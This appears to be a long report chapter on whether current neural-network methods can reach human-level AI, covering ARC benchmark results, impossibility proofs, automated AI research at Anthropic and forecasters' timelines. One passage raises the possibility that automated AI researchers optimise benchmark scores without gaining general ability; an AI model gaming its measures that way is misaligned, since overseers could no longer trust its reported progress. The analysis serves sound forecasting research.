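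The software around a model can affect this score as much as the model does. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Faisal reports that when its reasoning is also preserved between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rises from 70.3% to 100% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 49.8% to 97.5%. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its parameters. Part of this gain came from rerunning games on which it scored below 80, this time with more reasoning, and keeping the better result.

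A test can fail to reveal an ability that a system already has. In July 2026, the best verified score on the private games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 7.78%, and readers could easily have concluded that language models were unable to explore. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that much of the failure came from discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

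These results are also relevant to whether a model with frozen parameters can adapt. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an openly available model, that learned each ARC-AGI-3 game only by writing confirmed rules and rejected guesses in its own files. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours.

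High scores on ARC are weaker evidence of general intelligence than Chollet's argument suggests. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, which is higher than the best 2025 entry scored on the private puzzles. Nobody would expect a network that small to do office work. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but short games test only a few skills.

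### The other abilities on the list

Two more objections in the catalogue have failed in their original form. Marcus thought deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as the clauses within clauses of a long sentence. Language models now write and edit large programs, which have many levels of such structure. Researchers tested models' common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", asking what was too big. By 2019, models answered about 90% of these correctly. Critics then turned to harder tests, including ones about everyday physical situations.

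Researchers still disagree about transfer between tasks. Neural networks still need large amounts of data and have difficulty with continual learning. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) describes current models as still unable to learn the way people do.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Some critics try to show that current methods will fail whatever future experiments find. The most ambitious attempt is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program *A*, no larger than some fixed size, that meets a very low standard:

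*P*(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

- *s* is a situation, described in at most *n* bits.
- *A*(*s*) is what the program does in that situation.
- *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do there, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the program's chance of success if it picks a behaviour at random.
- ε(*n*) is a small margin above chance. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but not exponentially fast.

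For example, if people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, the program only has to succeed slightly more than 1% of the time. The engineer's method doesn't even have to find such a program reliably.

The proof uses another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must determine whether a small program predicts every answer correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such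 method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that their proof changes the problem partway through. It starts with examples of human behaviour, but the intractable problem allows any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including ones scrambled by a cryptographic code. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn *every* such pattern, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is among those too hard to learn.

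The same proof would apply to any learning task if its examples were described as loosely. Guerzhoy points out that it would imply a computer can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones, which is an easy task. Predicting text also involves learning what people do. Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. van Rooij and colleagues expect AI that seems human to fail under more rigorous tests, but their theorem doesn't specify the level of complexity at which the failures should begin.

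To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that learning from it is hard, while accounting for how a network's design makes some patterns much easier to learn than others. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. Even a repaired proof would apply only to systems that learn by imitation, not to those like AlphaZero that learn from whether their own attempts succeed.

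### Perfect logical reasoning

*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) makes a narrower claim about syllogisms. These are arguments with two premises, such as "all A are B" and "all B are C", and a conclusion, such as "all A are C". Of the 256 possible forms, 24 are valid. The paper defines symbolic-level reasoning as the ability to recognise every valid argument and construct a counterexample to every invalid one, even for inputs unlike the training data.

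Their main evidence comes from two systems. GPT-5 judged all 256 forms correctly when the terms were long random strings, but gave a wrong explanation for 25 of them. Euler Net, a network that takes the premises as pictures of overlapping circles, scored 56% on randomly generated pictures and 97.8% after 19 rounds of training on its own mistakes. It still went wrong on some inputs it was never meant to receive, such as a picture with half a circle, and after each correction there were still new kinds of unexpected input.

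Dong and colleagues infer that more data can't close the gap, but their arguments don't show this for current methods in general. They point out that "all A are C" and "some A are C" both follow from the premises above. A language model has to divide a total probability of 100% between the possible next words, so it can't give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. The model can still write both conclusions, or say that each is valid when asked separately. Dong and colleagues also argue that learning stops once a system reaches 100% accuracy. But training can continue past that point, because the loss keeps falling as the model assigns higher probability to the right answers. Developers can also reward correct explanations.

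Their experiments show that perfect scores on a finite test don't guarantee correct reasoning on every input. But people don't reason correctly on every input either, and often accept invalid syllogisms when the conclusion sounds true. An ability that people lack can't be necessary for human-level AI. Where perfect logic matters, a model can use a program to check its reasoning, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did.

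### Where the experts disagree

Researchers can agree about a network's weaknesses and still disagree about whether current methods will overcome them. For a study published in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. She identified 40 limitations and traced much of the disagreement to five open questions:

- **Abstraction:** whether networks can form abstract concepts from data or mostly learn surface patterns.
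- **Generalisation:** how far they can apply what they learn beyond the situations in their training data.
- **Explanatory models:** whether they need models of how the world works, and can learn them.
- **Planning:** whether it will emerge from training or engineers must design it.
- **Intervention:** whether a system can learn enough by observing or has to act on the world.

Results since then support the optimists most clearly on planning, because language models trained by reinforcement learning now plan when playing unfamiliar games. The question about intervention matters less than it did, because developers already train models by letting them act. Generalisation is the hardest question to settle. Leading models train on so much text that outsiders often can't tell whether a problem is new to them, and success on one new kind of problem doesn't show how well they will do on another.

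### From past objections to the next one

If even one of these objections is correct, neural networks lack an ability that human-level AI requires, so the remaining objections matter even though many others have failed. Suppose each remaining objection has a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others. If seven remain, there is a 52% chance that at least one is right (1 − 0.9⁷).

The failed objections are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers can most easily refute an objection that comes with a clear test, which also gives developers something to train for. SCAN and ARC both had answers that a program could check. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a system can ask a good scientific question or learn the unwritten rules of a workplace.

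The outside-view objections in the catalogue have a similar weakness. One is that pioneers of earlier methods repeatedly and wrongly predicted human-level AI. That is a reason for caution, but the sceptics' record is now poor too. Rodney Brooks argued in 2018 that some problems take a long time. Physicists first detected gravitational waves 99 years after Einstein predicted them, and Brooks expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. Another objection was that AI had made little progress on old goals such as answering open-ended questions and handling objects with a robot arm. Language models have since achieved the first, and robots are improving at the second.

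ARC Prize is trying to test one of the remaining objections. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones.

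## Using current AI to build its successors

If neural networks lack an essential ability, as some critics think, AI systems might find a way to add it. These critics usually assume that human researchers will have to do so. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters now discuss a version that starts earlier, because the first machine only has to be good at AI research. Even if it couldn't edit a video or fold a towel, it might work out how its successors could learn from experience, or from far fewer examples.

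This argument requires less of current methods than any of the others. Someone who believes that human-level AI needs a new learning algorithm can still accept it, provided that AI can find the algorithm without already having the abilities the algorithm would provide. The conclusion is slightly different, though, because if AI invents a new way of learning, the human-level AI that follows won't be a product of current methods in Christiano's sense. The argument also depends on a premise that the others don't need, that research done by AI will keep speeding up progress for long enough to matter.

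### When progress speeds up and when it fades

In a simple model, this premise depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much a developer gets out of a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, because researchers find the easier ideas first. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last.

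Now suppose that AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before:

| Returns (*r*) | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first four doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |
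| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48 and 96 months |

With returns of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Software can't improve without limit, but progress could be extremely fast until something stopped it. With returns of 0.5, automation speeds up progress at first, but the effect soon fades.

Nobody knows which row describes AI. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the returns for AI software at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that covers all three rows. In 2024, Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the returns for several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

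The model also assumes full automation. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however good AI is at the rest. Jones and Tonetti, economists who model the whole economy rather than AI research, find that "weak links" like this make acceleration from automation very slow.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. A small team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of two or three full-time employees. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff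 numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

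When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's figures more.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the pace of progress, could explain the results if we look only at Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation, but outsiders can't test them.

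METR guesses, though it is very uncertain, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

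Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

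The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the published evidence, since METR's conclusion relies on it. The published evidence consists of one company's scores on tests that its models have nearly mastered, and an estimate that depends heavily on the method of analysis. It is decent evidence that progress has sped up, but weak evidence for any particular multiple.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible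 that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the companies report

AI companies have also published figures on how much their staff use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more lines of code needn't mean better code. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February; and at OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

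Spending and lines of code measure what goes into research, so they can't show how much faster it produces results. Employee surveys are not much better. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the risk, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in estimating such effects. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time they save.

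### An experiment on research judgment

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill they call research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this skill separately from programming. They created eight research tasks, such as choosing data for pretraining, and gave each participant, either a model or a person, 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Participants could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI coding agent carried out everyone's experiments.

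The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient with compute. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

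This is the best public evidence that AI can do some of the thinking in research as well as writing code. But the quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Both trends can hold if extra compute adds little near the end of an attempt, because a slightly better result then counts as a large saving in compute. Which trend matters more depends on whether AI companies need to reach known goals faster or to get further than anyone has before.

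Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's model to see what would happen if the same trend held in real AI research. The chance that improving research taste alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Their tasks are small and easy to score, unlike much frontier research.

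### Why faster progress requires much faster staff

The AI Futures Project bases its calculations on METR's assessment, which Lifland and colleagues take to imply that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds it up by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is about the same. With the 1.4 that METR got for all developers, the factor would be only 1.32.

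A company whose staff become 1.7 times as productive will make less than 1.7 times as much progress, for two reasons given in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Some progress comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make those runs larger. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so working faster doesn't speed up discovery by the same amount.

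Suppose that better algorithms normally provide 60% of progress and growing compute provides the other 40%. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress has to be *x* times as fast, where:

0.4 + 0.6 × *x* = 1.7

This makes *x* about 2.2. If research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work nearly five times as fast (2.2²).

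Cotra estimates that researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double progress. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement, and she thinks it may now be about tenfold. Each researcher would need to do ten days of work in a day. Employing ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because they would have to coordinate and wait for one another. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

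The match is less impressive than it looks, because other estimates of the required gain differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that doubling progress would take about a fivefold gain, or about eightfold according to the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had suggested that the gain would have to be roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold. If Anthropic was right, a twelvefold speed-up would be far too small to explain what METR found.

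### From acceleration to dates

Lifland and colleagues use several methods to work out when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, meaning AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. Most extend a single trend:

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of improvement in research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
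| Labour uplift | How much faster employees say AI makes them, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each new point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop like the one above, assuming returns high enough for software alone to sustain it | Sometime in 2027 |
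| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July or September depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the model's settings. The two dates for uplift per index point depend on whether AI was already speeding up research a year ago. If all the speed-up came in the last twelve months, the trend is steeper, which gives the earlier date.

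Unlike the others, the last method filters simulated futures from the AI Futures Model, keeping only those in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large. The February date comes from simulations that the project had recently considered extreme, and it depends heavily on METR's figure being right. The date moves later when the filter also requires a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, which fits a more gradual rise.

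Several of the six methods rely on figures from the same company, so their agreement to within about 18 months is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. For example, the labour uplift method uses employees' own estimates, and the automation method uses Anthropic's judgment of when Claude is leading a task. If benchmark scores and self-reports both exaggerate how much AI helps, most of the dates will be too early.

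### Patel's inference from mathematics

Patel reaches a similar conclusion from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, because it too consists largely of well-defined problems with results that a computer can measure.

Current AI could help build its successors partly because much progress in AI comes from combining known ideas. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Several researchers had already found that a mechanism called attention lets a network connect distant parts of a text and makes training easier to run in parallel. AI systems are very good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and they can keep trying combinations long after a person would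 give up.

Improvements found on one problem tend to help with others. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. Developers first trained reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. Patel expects that if AI researchers found a better learning algorithm, it would help almost everywhere, including in work such as video editing that AI still does badly. Patel imagines a year with as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

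A new training method is harder to check than a finished proof, and this is the most important weakness in the comparison with mathematics. Researchers may need an expensive training run to find out whether a method works. A small test is cheaper but can mislead, because some innovations help large models much more than small ones.

### Whether experiments will run short of compute

Erdil argued on Patel's podcast in April 2025 that algorithms have improved so quickly largely because developers had more and more compute to test ideas on. If so, millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. How severe this would be depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that labour and compute matter equally today and that compute then stays fixed while labour grows to *n* times its present level. Two standard formulas give very different results:

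| Research labour (*n*) | Pace if thinking can partly replace experiments (√*n*) | Pace if it mostly can't (2*n*/(*n* + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 2.0 times |

In the second case, algorithms could never improve more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers there were. Past data doesn't show which formula is more accurate. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted models of this kind to the records of four AI companies. One version implied that labour can easily replace compute, but the version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments implied that it can't.

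If METR is right, its result is evidence against the second formula. If algorithms provide 60% of progress, doubling their pace would make overall progress at most 1.6 times as fast, but AI has supposedly already made it 1.7 times as fast. However, the lower end of METR's range, 1.3, is compatible with the formula.

Davidson and others reply that AI researchers could get more from the same chips by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and choosing more informative ones. TasteVal supports the last point, since a model that needs less than half as much compute as an expert in effect more than doubles the supply. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details, and a tenfold speed-up might be seriously constrained by limits that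 don't matter at twofold.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Naam's comparison with Intel raises a different problem, that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times in the same period. In the simple model, that is a return of around 5, far above the level at which a closed loop speeds up, so the increase is less discouraging than it sounds. Better chips helped engineers design the next generation but didn't replace the engineers. Progress stayed steady because Intel added research effort mostly by hiring, and that effort doubled only about once a decade.

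The calculation leaves out the rising cost of chip factories, so the real returns were lower. It also can't show that the returns for AI software are equally high. It does show that ideas can get much harder to find without stopping an acceleration, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough. According to Cotra, this condition is already hard to meet at Anthropic, where the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress.

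### Whether AI can judge its own research

Deciding which questions are worth asking is harder to test than running experiments well. TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose questions, because the researchers chose the problems. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the published literature. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so a 40-hour task may not give anyone much reason to invent anything.

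Other results show clearer weaknesses. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, as it often is in real research, two models became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments, but at the present rate their predictions will not come close to the best possible until about 2030.

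In an older interview for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Erdil said that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own, and that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder. The first claim is no longer true, but the second is still consistent with METR's finding that AI can't yet contribute to the most important parts of training without people.

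One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't exploit. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as prediction error on text a model hasn't seen, or whether a model trained only on old texts could work out general relativity. Patel also paid for a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress than better network designs. Most of the gains came from filtering text and producing synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without experts in other fields.

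This answers part of the objection. Pretraining has a clear measure of success, and AI could probably take over much of the work on it. But Patel has also pointed out that companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for individual skills. A system that can quickly improve pretraining might still have to wait for someone to define good legal advice.

### Whether better AI research leads to better everything

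*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence, because even fully automated research might produce AI that is excellent at tasks its developers can score and mediocre at others. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Automated researchers that optimise for benchmark scores could raise them much faster than human researchers without getting any closer to general ability.

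Naam's data on practical work suggest that AI inside OpenAI can reliably complete only tasks that take people minutes, while benchmarks suggest it can complete tasks that take hours. If so, a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores may mean a much smaller change in useful work. METR's estimate has the same limitation because it covers only well-specified tasks.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, accepts that every benchmark has flaws but relies on the overall trend across many benchmarks. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of flaws in individual tests, but not of flaws common to nearly all of them, such as consisting of tasks that are easy to score.

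Patel's better reply is that the discoveries tend to be general. The disagreement is then about what current AI lacks. If it lacks a single learning algorithm, as Sutton and Sutskever suspect, automated researchers could find it, test it on unfamiliar games and use it to improve AI at every kind of work. If AI instead needs separate data and feedback for thousands of skills, automated research would speed up data collection but couldn't replace it, and progress would be much slower in fields where good work takes years to recognise.

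## How different authors' timelines compare

Researchers who disagree about what current AI lacks also disagree about dates, with forecasts ranging from next year to the next century. The figures below for Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil come from a debate that Patel published on November 27, 2026. Sarma and colleagues report the figures for LeCun, Metaculus and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Estimate | Method | Are current methods enough? |
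|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 | Survey | Not asked |
| The same researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 | Survey | Not asked |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, without physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 | Survey | Not asked |
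| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2033 | Combined public forecasts | Not asked |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Trends and a model | Yes |
| The same authors | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and a model | AI may find new ones |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Automated AI research | AI may find new ones |
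| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 | Progress in mathematics | AI may find new ones |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Judgement | Not specified |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Judgement | Not specified |
| Christiano | October 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Judgement | Not specified |
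| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level work in several fields | One to two years | AI helping to build AI | Yes |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal | Implied |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 50% by 2030 | Judgement | One or two breakthroughs may be missing |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | "several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer | Judgement | No, AI needs world models |
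| Brooks | January 2018 | A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | History of technology | No |

Christiano has since become more worried about short timelines. By November 2026 he had argued on Patel's podcast that extreme superintelligence could come soon. Marcus prefers making bets to predicting dates, and at the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027.

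Some people who doubt current methods still expect human-level AI fairly soon. LeCun thinks language models can't reach human level, yet his estimate of "several years if not a decade" is earlier than the median in either expert survey. He evidently expects researchers to develop the missing methods in that time. Sarma and colleagues describe a separate group of economic sceptics, who may expect capable AI early but think that regulation, slow-moving organisations and a shortage of robots will delay its effects until the 2040s or later. Their view is compatible with forecasts of AGI by 2030.

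### Differences that come from definitions

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116. This unexplained gap is the clearest sign of how much the definition of human-level AI can affect a forecast. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't the result of one unusual sample.

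The preceding questions about particular jobs may have contributed to the difference. One of them asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and someone who has just done that may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. The two forecasts are much closer at the early end, with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

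The averaging method can make the combined dates even later, because a minority who answer "never" can shift them by many years. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, counting "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents say "never", the average probability reaches 50% only when the average among the others reaches 62.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 also needs adjusting before it can be compared with the others, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the panel's forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. Multiplying 62.5% by 80% gives 50%, so the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. The question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could happen some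 time after a company builds it.

Forecasting websites need precise rules for deciding when an event has happened, and these can exclude cases that most people would count. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035. OpenAI's staff directed the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so that proof may not count.

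### How wording changes the answer

Even with one definition, researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. They asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way, but answers to the first question implied a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, and answers to the second implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away.

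This difference is larger than the revision between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. The revision still seems real, because even the question wording that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter predicted wait than the combined forecast of 2022.

The researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own field had covered since they joined it. At the same rate, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 years. Grace and colleagues see the effects of wording as evidence that even the averaged answers are not an accurate guide. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so many may have formed their forecasts while filling in the survey.

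### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both estimates are for the same event, so definitions can't explain their disagreement.

Erdil traces the difference to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI repeatedly improves its own software while the supplies of chips and outside data stay roughly fixed. This feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before fading, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years.

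Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to completely automating AI research and gives them a slightly better than even chance of doing so in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot afterwards, though he isn't certain. The disagreement is thus mostly about how long the loop of AI speeding up AI research would last.

Their medians make the disagreement look bigger than it is. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will surpass all experts by 2029 if the software loop works, and otherwise at some point between 2030 and 2060, with each year equally likely. If one gives the loop a 55% chance of working and the other gives it 20%, the first has a median before 2029 and the second has a median around 2041. Yet evidence four times as likely if the loop works as if it doesn't would be enough to move a forecaster from 20% to 50%. The two men being compared agreed that the difference in their own probabilities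 was not huge.

Some of their predictions for 2027 will be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. If Erdil is right, AI will have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, but that alone wouldn't show that it can automate research.

People can also agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward human-level AI can expect rapid gains on them and still have long timelines.

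### Whether researchers think scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is good evidence that most respondents didn't expect larger versions of the systems of the time to be enough. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's claim, which also allows new network designs and training signals. A respondent who expected AGI to come from neural networks with better memory and much more reinforcement learning might well have answered "unlikely". Most respondents worked at universities, and they answered before the mathematical results of 2026.

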